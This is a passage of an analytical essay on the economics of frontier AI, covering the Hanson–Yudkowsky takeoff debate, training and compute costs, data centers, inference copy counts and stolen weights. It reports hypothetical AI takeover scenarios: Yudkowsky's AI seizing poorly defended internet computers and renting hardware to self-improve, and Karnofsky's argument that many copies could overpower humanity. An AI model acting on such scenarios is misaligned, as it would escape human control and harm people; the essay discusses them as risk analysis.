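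A compact design therefore needs fewer programmers, but the developer still has to pay for the learning and for the failed experiments that come before anyone knows which short program to write. Evolution found the short program for human intelligence by trying out an immense number of animals.

### Premise 3: self-improvement replaces staff and money

Hanson tested this premise with UberTool, an imagined company that aimed to dominate most industries. He found a real counterpart in Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson thought the team had failed to outpace the rest of the world because most tools need thousands of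 small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team with an AI should do better.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. A word processor makes it easier to move text around, but the writer still has to think of the argument. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing is due to the typewriter, the 20% gain he expected would have been 2%, and little of that would help anyone invent the next tool.

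Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, measured the strength of such a loop with a number from nuclear physics. In a uranium pile, k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron gives rise to. In an AI project, it is the further improvement that each unit of improvement makes possible. If k stays constant and below one, a first gain of g grows to

g + gk + gk² + gk³ + … = g ÷ (1 − k)

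At k = 0.5 the total is twice the first gain, and at k = 0.9 it is ten times. People still have to supply the first gain each time, so a project with a low k still needs its staff. When k is one or more, the total has no limit, and the number of people who started the process hardly matters.

Yudkowsky described three cases. In the "intelligence fizzle", k is less than one, because each further step in performance takes exponentially more computing power. In the "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above one, as it has been for the world economy, and no single AI contributes more than a tiny fraction of the progress. He attributed the combustion view roughly to Hanson, noting that Hanson had not confirmed it. In the "intelligence explosion", k is well above one and the returns come quickly. This is the only case in which one system can progress without the rest of the world.

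His evidence for the explosion came from evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains do not seem to have become exponentially harder to evolve. Hanson had objected to an earlier version of this argument in 2008, saying that a fourfold difference in brain size was far from sufficient to rule out diminishing returns. He also argued that anyone can get infinite growth in a mathematical model by picking two things that speed each other up and leaving out everything that slows them down, but in practice dozens of factors change together and growth is usually just exponential.

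Yudkowsky also explained how a small project could get enough hardware. In *Hard Takeoff*, he imagined an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the changes it had already identified. It could take over poorly defended computers on the internet, and it could also find work in unlimited demand, rent a lot of computing power and use half of it to pay the bills. By his guess about returns, 10,000 times as much hardware would cut the fifty years only to five, but he relied on the improvements made in that time to speed up later ones.

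A commenter called Phil pointed out that people would do all the work of improving the AI until it was very intelligent, possibly for many years, and that even then it would depend on people to build its parts. Yudkowsky's account is consistent with this objection, because he expected the fastest growth to begin only when the AI understood AI research well enough to rewrite the standard textbook. Self-improvement could then make the last stage cheap, but somebody would first have to pay for a machine that good. A small team could afford one only if insight and a compact design were nearly enough by themselves to build it.

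### Premise 4: one project can keep its gains

Yudkowsky expected an AI's improvements to stay with that AI because other AIs could not use them. Even two copies of the same program could not read each other's concept of an apple if they had formed it separately, and the designs he had seen at AGI conferences differed much more than two copies would. A programmer in 2008 could get raw data for a new AI but could not buy ready-made knowledge to plug into it, and Yudkowsky thought improvements to the code would be just as hard to trade.

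Hanson attributed this to visionaries' habit of starting from scratch. Commercial developers try much harder to follow common standards and share what they can, and he thought groups that did this would usually beat loners. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later account by someone who followed the debate, illustrates his view with gears, the steam engine and the railroad, each of which gave other inventors something to build on. The field has since moved in Hanson's direction. Most leading developers build on the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017, and a technique that works in one laboratory often works in another.

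Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on more than their tone suggests. Hanson listed conditions that let one competitor pull far ahead, and Yudkowsky accepted them all and added more. A competitor is more likely to pull far ahead when a design depends on a few crucial choices, while leaks and shared standards reduce its lead. The list also includes unequal resources, so a project can get ahead by being rich as well as by being clever. If wealth can put a project ahead, keeping gains private helps a large project at least as much as a small one.

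Hanson returned to the question in 2014, after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He asked how one small project could improve software so much faster than the rest of the world, which is already trying as hard as it can. He argued that a system that innovates well across many fields probably needs thousands of good parts, and a small project cannot improve them all. If better software makes it easier to write still better software, people outside the project benefit too. A project that isolates itself stops others from building on its work, but it also gives up revenue it could have used to grow. Hanson compared the idea to a blacksmith in the year 1000 who expects to forge "industry" by himself and carry it into the town square.

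Yudkowsky had given his answer the year before. Inventors have reinvested their discoveries for thousands of years, but none could enlarge their own brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the way they think. An AI could do all three, and nobody could match it without a similar machine. This is a good answer if the first such AI has no close rivals. If several projects are a few months apart and use similar methods, most of the advantage has to come from a very high k.

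A project's speed also depends on how much of its progress it creates itself. In the debate, Yudkowsky pointed out that Engelbart had to buy chips from Intel and power from the electric company, and could not improve either. He calculated that if a team creates only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% gain in its own productivity speeds things up by only 0.5%. He thought a self-improving AI could avoid this limit because its early gains would come from better software and existing computers, before anyone had to build a chip factory. On the curve that Kaplan's group measured, however, each further 11% cut in the loss takes ten times the computing power, unless somebody finds a better method. A team that has already rented all the hardware it can afford has to ask its investors for more money and justify the spending.

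## What frontier development costs now

By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. In the five years since its founding, it had spent only about $9 billion more than its customers paid it, so the amount raised is a poor guide to what the work cost. Better figures exist for single training runs, a year of research and whole companies, ranging from tens of millions of dollars to tens of billions.

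### A single training run

In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) based their amortized costs on how quickly hardware loses value. They assumed that a chip loses about 28% of its value in a year, because newer chips do more computing for the same money. A run that occupies a cluster for three months therefore costs about 8% of the cluster's value at the start, plus electricity. They estimated that the hardware for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost $800 million to buy. They estimated the cost of the final training run at $40 million for GPT-4 and $30 million for Gemini Ultra.

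To measure growth, they took 41 models released from late 2015 to the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of cost against release date. The slope corresponds to the 2.4-fold yearly growth (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). Release date accounts for only 58% of the variation, so single models can lie far from the line. Google's chips are another source of error because Google did not sell them, and the team had to estimate what they cost to make. Excluding the models trained on those chips raises the growth estimate to about threefold a year.

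The split between hardware, staff and energy is based on much less evidence. It covers only GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. The team counted the contributors each developer named, guessed how much of their time they had given (typically a fifth, except for Gemini Ultra), and valued a full-time year at about $330,000. The top of the hardware range is 64% in the paper and 67% in the team's online summary. Much of the staff cost is company stock, and excluding it lowers the staff share from 29–49% to 19–33%.

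### Has any run cost a billion dollars?

If the cost of the largest training run grew 2.4-fold a year from GPT-4 onward, it would reach about $1 billion at the start of 2027. The confidence interval for that growth rate gives a range of about $560 million to $2.3 billion, without counting other uncertainties.

No public estimate of the cost of a single training run seems to have reached a billion dollars. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the money, chips and power behind AI, keeps a database of models with estimated training costs. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run in that database over time. In July 2026 the record was in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. If GPT-4 cost $40 million, the record was about $400 million and had grown about twofold a year, which is at the bottom of Cottier's range.

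The true record may be higher, because the database has costs for only some models, and developers publish less about their largest runs than they once did. The figure also depends on the accounting method. Poleg's chart shows amortized costs in 2023 dollars. Costs calculated at rental rates are about twice as high, and on that basis the record run might come to nearly $900 million in 2026 dollars.

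People inside the industry have given higher figures. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2024 that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single training run that year. OpenAI probably did not spend that much on one run, since Denain and Wu estimate that its 2024 spending on final training runs for released models, including GPT-4.5, totaled about $500 million.

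### Why GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5

A better model does not always need a larger training run. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. That autumn, researchers at Epoch argued that GPT-5 had probably taken less compute to train, although it was clearly the stronger model. They had to infer this because OpenAI had not published the training compute for either model.

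Their explanation starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. This stage used nearly all the compute until late 2024. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, mainly in this way. Meanwhile, OpenAI had found with its o1 model that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers greatly improved reasoning and needed only a small fraction of the compute used in pretraining.

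As an invented example, suppose pretraining takes 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes one. Ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total from 101 to 110. If the developer also starts from a smaller model whose pretraining took a third as much compute, the total is about 43, and the result may still be better than a large model with little reinforcement learning. A company with a fixed supply of chips might therefore choose the smaller model.

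OpenAI could in principle have combined a huge model with a lot of reinforcement learning, but the Epoch researchers thought it didn't have time. Reinforcement learning on that scale needs many more practice problems and experiments, and competitors were releasing new models every few months. The researchers expected the saving to be temporary, because once reinforcement learning makes up a large part of the total, increasing it tenfold becomes expensive.

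OpenAI may also have cut its spending by a smaller proportion than its compute. During reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time generating attempts at problems, which leaves much of each chip's capacity idle. Denain and Wu assume utilization of 5–20% for this stage (their appendix gives 1–10%), compared with 15–35% for pretraining. On these assumptions, a FLOP of reinforcement learning typically costs at least twice as much as a FLOP of pretraining.

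### The research behind a run

To account for experiments, failed attempts and testing, Cottier and colleagues multiplied the compute of the final run by a factor between 1.2 and 4, which they derived from older models such as GPT-3 and from Meta's use of its machines. By Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research compute in 2024, about $500 million of it on final runs, which gives a factor of about ten. The two factors are not quite comparable, because the $5 billion includes basic research and work on models that OpenAI never released, while Cottier and colleagues' factor applies to the development of one model. Even so, 1.2 now looks far too low for a company at the frontier.

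OpenAI's $5 billion is an outside estimate. The two Chinese developers in the comparison, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. MiniMax spent $141 million in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final training runs from the size of the models each company released, allowing for a three-month delay between spending and release. By their estimate, final runs made up 22.6% of MiniMax's spending, or about $32 million, and 12.3% of Z.ai's, or about $27 million.

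Much of the difference between the two shares comes from one video model, MiniMax's Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, though the 90% interval still runs from 6.4% to 23.5%. Z.ai's share may be too high because its reported spending covers only fees to outside providers and leaves out the equipment the company owns.

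The exact shares are much less certain than the conclusion that final runs use a minority of research compute. OpenAI's share would reach one half only if Denain and Wu were wrong by a factor of five.

### What the companies spend in a year

Anthropic's accounts became public on 26 October, when it filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A week later it added results for July to September. Auditors check the annual figures in a prospectus but usually not the quarterly ones.

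Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and $7.3 billion in 2025, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that thezvi quotes. Periodista Digital's *Anthropic se prepara para salir a bolsa tras crecer un 1200 %* (2026) reports that it spent $18.81 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Subtracting first-half spending leaves about $9.9 billion for the third quarter, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. Epoch calculates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

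Anthropic's computing probably grew less than the third-quarter figure suggests. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the loss to capacity the company bought at short notice. Anthropic acknowledges that it typically pays more per unit for such capacity, which made up about half of the quarter's compute bill if all $5 billion fell in that quarter.

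Part of this money serves customers and part pays for new models. Tom's Hardware separated the two as far as the accounts allow:

| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most (estimate) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
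| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

Two-thirds of Anthropic's compute in 2026 went to training, research and internal use. This figure overstates training in one respect, because it includes staff using Claude in their work. Anthropic also could not meet customer demand, so the split partly reflects how it chose to ration its chips.

If final training runs took a tenth of Anthropic's research compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, Anthropic spent about $600 million on them in the first half of 2026, spread over several models. If they took 22.6%, as at MiniMax, it spent about $1.3 billion. A single run could have cost more than a billion dollars only in the second case, and it would have used most of the $1.3 billion.

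OpenAI has postponed its stock-market listing until 2027, but its audited accounts for 2025 leaked through the journalist Ed Zitron. The *Financial Times* verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, and nearly half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. For 2026 it has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute, roughly three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer*. That implies about $17 billion in 2025, close to what OpenAI paid Microsoft that year, so the two sources are compatible.

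Google DeepMind may have as much computing power as OpenAI, but it is part of a larger company, and outsiders cannot see its budget. Epoch estimates that DeepMind's chips at the end of 2025 were equivalent to between 1 million and 2.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit. Any estimate of Gemini's development cost has to start from that wide range.

### What they have promised to spend

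Anthropic left the total of its contractual obligations blank in its first public filing. On 2 November it reported $895.4 billion, and another $150 billion to $175 billion that it may have to pay under arrangements with no fixed amount, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). Eight days later it raised the first figure to $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Some of the payments extend to 2045.

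Of that total, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic spent about $22 billion on compute in the year to September 2026, so contracts it has already signed would roughly triple its annual compute spending. Much of the $900.9 billion is for capacity not yet built, and a large part of that capacity will serve customers if demand continues. Anthropic must make many of the payments whether or not it uses the capacity. Hindustan Times reports that Amodei has said the company could go bankrupt if revenue grew fivefold in a year when it had planned for tenfold.

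Anthropic rents most of this hardware, as Yudkowsky in 2000 expected his own institute to do, but its arrangements are far more elaborate. In one kind of deal, investors set up a separate company that borrows money, buys chips and leases them to Anthropic. The chipmaker Broadcom promises to cover the debt if necessary. The first of these deals raised $35 billion, and Broadcom announced another, for $63 billion, on the day Anthropic filed its prospectus.

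Some of the capacity comes from a direct competitor, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which develops the Grok models. Its parent company, SpaceX, went public in June 2026. Anthropic has agreed to rent Nvidia chips from SpaceXAI for up to $120.5 billion into 2029. The rent will be about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, which Tom's Hardware reports is due in December 2026. That is $37 billion a year, nearly as much as Anthropic's entire compute spending at the third-quarter rate, but either side can cancel the contract on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

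### The largest data centers

In September 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis was the largest operating AI data center in Epoch AI's data, at about 946 megawatts. By November, Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, had overtaken it at 1,037 megawatts, while Colossus 2 was unchanged and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was at 824 (Epoch AI, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026). For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

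These figures are capacities for the computing hardware alone, without cooling. Epoch expects about 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so New Carlisle could easily be as small as 740 megawatts, and nobody can be sure which of the three is the largest. Epoch also estimated that on 3 December its data center database covered only 46% of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

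Larger sites are under construction. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028, and New Carlisle about 1,925. Computing capacity grows faster than power because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch estimates that the record computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, more than tripling each year.

A typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to a May 2026 Epoch analysis by Amelia Michael and Ben Cottier. Servers account for 60% of the lifetime cost of owning such a site. At $38 billion per gigawatt, New Carlisle would have cost about $39 billion, although Amazon may have paid less because it designs many of its own chips.

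A site this size is large enough for a billion-dollar training run. If a little over half of the $38 billion pays for servers and networking, and a developer uses the whole site for one three-month run, the run costs between $1.5 billion and $2 billion by Cottier's method. In practice, companies divide these sites among many jobs and may also divide them among customers. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 2, but Anthropic and the software company Cursor also use it, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you* (2026), which draws on Epoch's data.

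### The companies that build them

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft pay for much of this construction. Their combined capital spending was $224 billion in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025, and Quartz (2026) gives projections of $600 billion to $700 billion for 2026. In June, Epoch projected that capital spending by these four companies and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, so they would have to borrow or draw on savings for the rest.

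Most of the $700 billion pays for things other than the race to AGI. Some of it secures leases and power contracts for later years or maintains existing systems, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes. The four companies also use their machines for search, advertising and social media, and rent them to thousands of other businesses. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that the five best-equipped frontier developers probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. They use part of that to serve customers, as Anthropic's accounts show, and only a fraction of the rest for final training runs.

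Adding capital spending to the developers' budgets would also count the same machines twice. Amazon buys the servers at New Carlisle and records them as capital spending, and Anthropic then rents them and records the rent as compute. The rent is the better measure of what one AI project costs. Capital spending shows how much someone had to spend on hardware before the project could rent it.

### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

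People often compare AI development with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, or roughly $35 billion in 2026 dollars when adjusted for consumer prices. Apollo, which landed people on the Moon, cost about $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973. That is roughly $260 billion now, though the estimate can fall to about $150 billion with a narrower definition of the program and a different price index.

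| | Cost | Compared with the Manhattan Project |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, final run | $40 million | 0.1% |
| Costliest run in Epoch's data, July 2026 | about $400 million | 1% |
| OpenAI's research compute, 2024 | about $5 billion | 14% |
| Anthropic's compute, third quarter of 2026 | $9.9 billion | 28% |
| One-gigawatt data center | $38 billion | 1.1 times |
| OpenAI's planned compute, 2026 | about $50 billion | 1.4 times |
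| Apollo, 1960–1973 | about $260 billion | 7 times |
| Capital spending of four companies, 2026 | up to $700 billion | 20 times |

Whether AI has reached the scale of the Manhattan Project depends on which AI cost is counted. A final training run costs about a hundredth as much as the project did, while OpenAI's compute for a single year, including what it uses to serve customers, costs more than the whole project. Apollo's total cost is still larger than any one AI developer's annual spending, but NASA spread it over fourteen years.

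The American economy is also much larger than it was then, so the same amount of money is less of a burden. Deborah Stine of the Congressional Research Service calculated in 2008 that each project took about 0.4% of US economic output in its peak year. In 2026 that share would be nearly $130 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic together are spending about $90 billion a year on compute, or a little under 0.3%. The four large companies' capital spending is more than 2%, well above either project's peak, but it covers sites around the world and many uses besides frontier AI.

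Taxpayers paid the whole cost of the two government projects, which had nothing to sell. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $17 billion, well above its compute bill of $9.9 billion. A company can keep spending at this rate as long as customers pay for the models it already has. It has to convince lenders that those customers will stay, but it doesn't have to convince a government that the final goal is worth the money.

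The Manhattan Project also resembled the AI companies in spending only a small share of its budget on design. More than 80% of the money went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the bomb, took about 4%. An estimate that covered only the design work would have come to about $1.4 billion in today's money and missed most of the project's cost.

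## Why training costs so much more than running a copy

A trained AI model is a file that its owner can copy for almost nothing, whereas each extra atomic bomb needed more uranium or plutonium. Running one copy takes a tiny fraction of the hardware used to train the model. Training requires only about three times as much arithmetic per word as running, so most of the gap comes from the enormous amount of text a model processes in training.

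### From one training run to 700,000 copies

Language models handle text in tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word on average. A dense model uses every weight to process every token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) counts one multiplication and one addition per weight, so a model with N weights needs about 2N FLOP to produce a token.

Training on a token takes about 6N. The model first makes its prediction, which costs 2N. The training program then works backward from the error. For each weight, it calculates how the error depends on that weight and how it depends on the signal that came in through it, which it needs in order to correct earlier parts of the network. Each calculation takes another multiplication and addition, which adds 4N. For D tokens of text, then:

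training compute ≈ 6ND

A cluster that does this in T seconds performs 6ND ÷ T FLOP a second. If the same chips then generate text at the same utilization, dividing by 2N gives their output:

tokens per second ≈ (6ND ÷ T) ÷ 2N = 3D ÷ T

N cancels out. A larger model costs more to run, but it also needed a proportionally larger cluster to train in the same time.

Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A cluster that did this in 100 days could then generate about 7 million tokens a second, enough to run some 700,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each. A single copy at that speed would need about 63,000 years to generate as many tokens as were used in training.

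*Counting AGIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, collects earlier estimates of this kind. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, assumed that training GPT-4 took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 115 days and concluded that OpenAI could run 300,000 copies at 10 tokens a second. In 2024 Amodei expected that the machines used to train a future model could run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

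The number of workers the hypothetical cluster could replace depends on how much text each worker is assumed to produce. According to the essay, people type about 1.2 tokens a second and read about 5.3. At typing speed, the cluster could replace 6 million typists.

### Reading, memory and reinforcement learning

A working copy also has to read, and in Epoch's typical case it reads 8,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes. Reading a token takes about 2N operations, the same as writing one, so each written token takes nine times the arithmetic and the number of copies falls from 700,000 to 77,000.

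Memory can reduce the number much further. In training, a model can process many tokens of a text at once, because the whole text already exists. When it generates text, each token depends on the one before, so the chips have to fetch the weights from memory again for every step. Epoch's example is Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model whose trillion weights fill 500 gigabytes at half a byte each. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips needs about 0.87 milliseconds to fetch them, whether it is serving one person or hundreds. With one user, the chips' arithmetic units are idle nearly all the time. Epoch calculates that it takes about 870 simultaneous users to keep them fully busy.

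Each user also needs a cache, which holds intermediate results so the model doesn't have to reprocess earlier text. For Kimi K2.6, the cache takes about 280 megabytes at 8,500 tokens and about 4 gigabytes at 128,000. The chips have to fetch it for every new token, and users with different conversations cannot share it. Epoch estimated that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens a second in short exchanges, but only 500 million if the model had to read 128,000 tokens first. If the invented cluster lost output in the same proportion, its 77,000 copies would fall to about 2,000. That figure is probably too low for agents, programs that work through a task in many steps, because Epoch treats every request as new and an agent can usually keep its cache from one step to the next.

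Peak FLOP/s is therefore a poor measure of how many copies a chip can run. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, measured the world's AI chips with an index that also counts memory and the links between chips. Their capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. However, the index measures potential capacity. When Epoch checked it against a newer model, Kimi K3, real output was about half the prediction, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

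Kimi K2.6 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it divides most of its weights into groups and uses only a few groups at a time. For each token, it uses 32 billion of its trillion weights. This reduces the arithmetic in both training and use, so 3D ÷ T still holds. But if the training cost is already known, the estimated number of copies rises when we learn that a model has this design. *Counting AGIs* gets ten times as many copies of GPT-4 when it assumes that only a tenth of the weights are active. The design doesn't save memory in the same way, because a busy server has to keep all the groups in memory.

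Reinforcement learning adds training compute that depends little on how much text the developer collected, since the model writes its own attempts at each problem. If it doubles the invented model's training compute, a developer who still wants to finish in 100 days needs a cluster twice as large, which can then run 1.4 million copies. With the original cluster, training takes 200 days and the number of copies stays at 700,000. But reinforcement learning also teaches models to write out long chains of reasoning, so each copy may take much longer to finish a task.

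### Many copies from the first day

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, used this asymmetry in an argument about the dangers of AI, in his Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He supposed that somebody builds a human-level system around 2036, and took the costs of training and running it from a report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra. On those estimates, the computing power that trained the system could run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

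That would be more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and look for cheaper ways to run themselves. Karnofsky concluded that AI systems no smarter than people could overpower humanity by their numbers, if they wanted to and worked together. The argument depends only on a developer using the training cluster to run copies once training is over, not on superintelligence or a long period of self-improvement.

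The size of this workforce is uncertain. The resources used in the invented training run could run only about 190,000 copies for a year, less than a thousandth of Karnofsky's number, because he assumes that training takes far more resources relative to running a copy. That is still far more researchers than any AI company employs, and the copies would work around the clock. The more serious doubt is whether a copy running at 10 tokens a second does a person's work. *Counting AGIs* considers systems that need anywhere from 1 to 10,000 tokens for each one a person needs. At 1,000, the 190,000 copies would do the work of only 190 people.

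Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, started from hardware supply instead. The supply of fast memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make, so Li and Bye projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027 and converted them into a number of GB300 chips. They multiplied that number by how many agents each chip could run at once, counting one continuous session of a model as an agent.

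Epoch AI estimates that the chips could run 33 to 171 million agents with today's frontier models. Running day and night, these agents would work as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million people in office and professional jobs that these agents might do. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper open-weight model, the same chips could run 1.9 billion agents. These comparisons cover only working hours, not the quality of the work. Many companies will share the chips and will also want them for training, and slow data center construction could delay their use.

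AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario for the arrival of superintelligence, projects that by the end of 2027 the leading developer will use only 6% of its compute to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. The forecast assumes that the developer first makes significant gains in efficiency.

### What Moravec's machine could do

Moravec based his 1988 estimate of 10¹³ operations a second on the retina, the best understood large circuit in the nervous system. He judged that a computer would need a billion operations a second to detect edges and motion as well as the retina does, and he multiplied that by ten thousand for the whole brain. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec (1998) compared the volumes of the retina and the brain, multiplied by a hundred thousand instead, and got 10¹⁴. In the 1970s he had counted switching operations in the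 brain and arrived at 10¹². He recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that people found that estimate "horribly pessimistic".

Moravec's price forecasts have held up well. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10¹³ operations a second by 2010. Virginia Tech reached that speed in 2003 by connecting 1,100 Apple desktop computers for about $5.2 million. He expected a $1,000 machine to do the same by 2030, but Microsoft's Xbox Series X games console reached 1.2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in 2020 for $499, and in 2025 Nvidia released a $549 graphics card, the RTX 5070, with about 3 × 10¹³. The forecast was even more cautious after adjusting for inflation, since $1,000 in 1988 is worth more than $2,500 today. Moravec was thinking of general-purpose instructions, which are not quite equivalent to a graphics chip's operations, but the hardware beat his forecast by a wide margin.

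The higher estimate has fared nearly as well. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) expected cheap machines to have the necessary hardware in the 2020s. Nvidia's RTX 5090 card, which reaches about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999.

A copy of the hypothetical 100-billion-weight model writing 10 tokens a second needs 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, a fifth of Moravec's 1988 figure. A machine as fast as his could run the model, given enough memory, but would need over 30,000 years to perform the 10²⁵ operations of a large training run. Even at the 1998 speed, it would need over 3,000 years.

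Moravec knew that speed was not enough. In a published exchange with Hanson about how much AI progress depends on hardware, he wrote that intelligence "requires Teraops as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge" (Hanson and Moravec, 1998). He wanted robots to acquire that knowledge in several stages, much as the human brain had evolved. His earliest cost figure was the closest to what AI companies now spend, but it was that high because of the price of computers in the 1970s. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) described an early magazine article in which he had "implausibly" called for billions of dollars of hardware to produce perhaps one humanlike machine.

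### Running weights that somebody else trained

Anyone who obtains a model's weights can use its abilities without paying to train it. In February 2023 Meta offered approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA models, the largest of which it had trained on 2,048 chips for about three weeks. Within about a week somebody had posted the files online, and within another week a programmer had the smallest version running on a MacBook.

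A much larger model is still easy to move. Over a one-gigabit connection, Kimi K2.6's 500 gigabytes would take a little over an hour. Epoch rated it the most capable open-weight model in May 2026, close to the level that GPT-5 had reached nine months earlier. The main requirement for running such a model is memory:

| Machine | Memory | Price | Open-weight model that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 5090 card, in a desktop computer | 32 GB | $1,999 for the card (January 2025) | OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, 21 billion weights |
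| Nvidia DGX Spark, a small desktop machine | 128 GB | $3,999 (October 2025) | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, 117 billion |
| Apple Mac Studio, largest version | 512 GB | about $9,500 (March 2025) | DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion |
| Server with eight Nvidia H100 chips | 640 GB | roughly $300,000 to buy | Kimi K2.6, 1 trillion |

These prices are probably too low now, because AI data centers buy so much memory that it has become scarce. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that the memory maker Micron expects worse shortages in 2027 and 2028. Renting eight chips instead of buying them costs $12 to $24 an hour, at the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume.

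The Mac Studio is far slower than the server but fast enough for one person. DeepSeek-R1 is also a mixture of experts and uses 37 billion weights per token, or about 18.5 gigabytes at half a byte each. The Mac can read 819 gigabytes a second from memory, so it could generate at most 44 tokens a second. Owners reported a little under 20.

Buying a model's output can be cheaper still. In May 2026, Moonshot charged $4 per million output tokens for its Kimi K2.6 model. At that price, a copy generating 10 tokens a second nonstop for a year would cost about $1,300, plus charges for input tokens. Epoch guessed that the price was close to Moonshot's cost of running the model.

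However, a thief who steals the weights still needs hardware to run as many copies as the developer does. After loading Kimi K2.6, the eight-chip server has about 140 gigabytes left for caches, enough for about thirty agents with long contexts at 4 gigabytes each. A thief who wanted a million agents would need more than 30,000 servers, or about $10 billion of hardware. Stolen weights are therefore most valuable to somebody who needs only a few copies or already owns many chips.

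### When running becomes the expensive part

Developers can also improve a model's answers by spending more each time it runs. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, or try a problem many times and compare the results. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7% of a set of ARC's original puzzles at a modest compute setting. With 172 times as much compute per puzzle, it solved 87.5%. The weights were the same both times, so all the extra cost was for inference.

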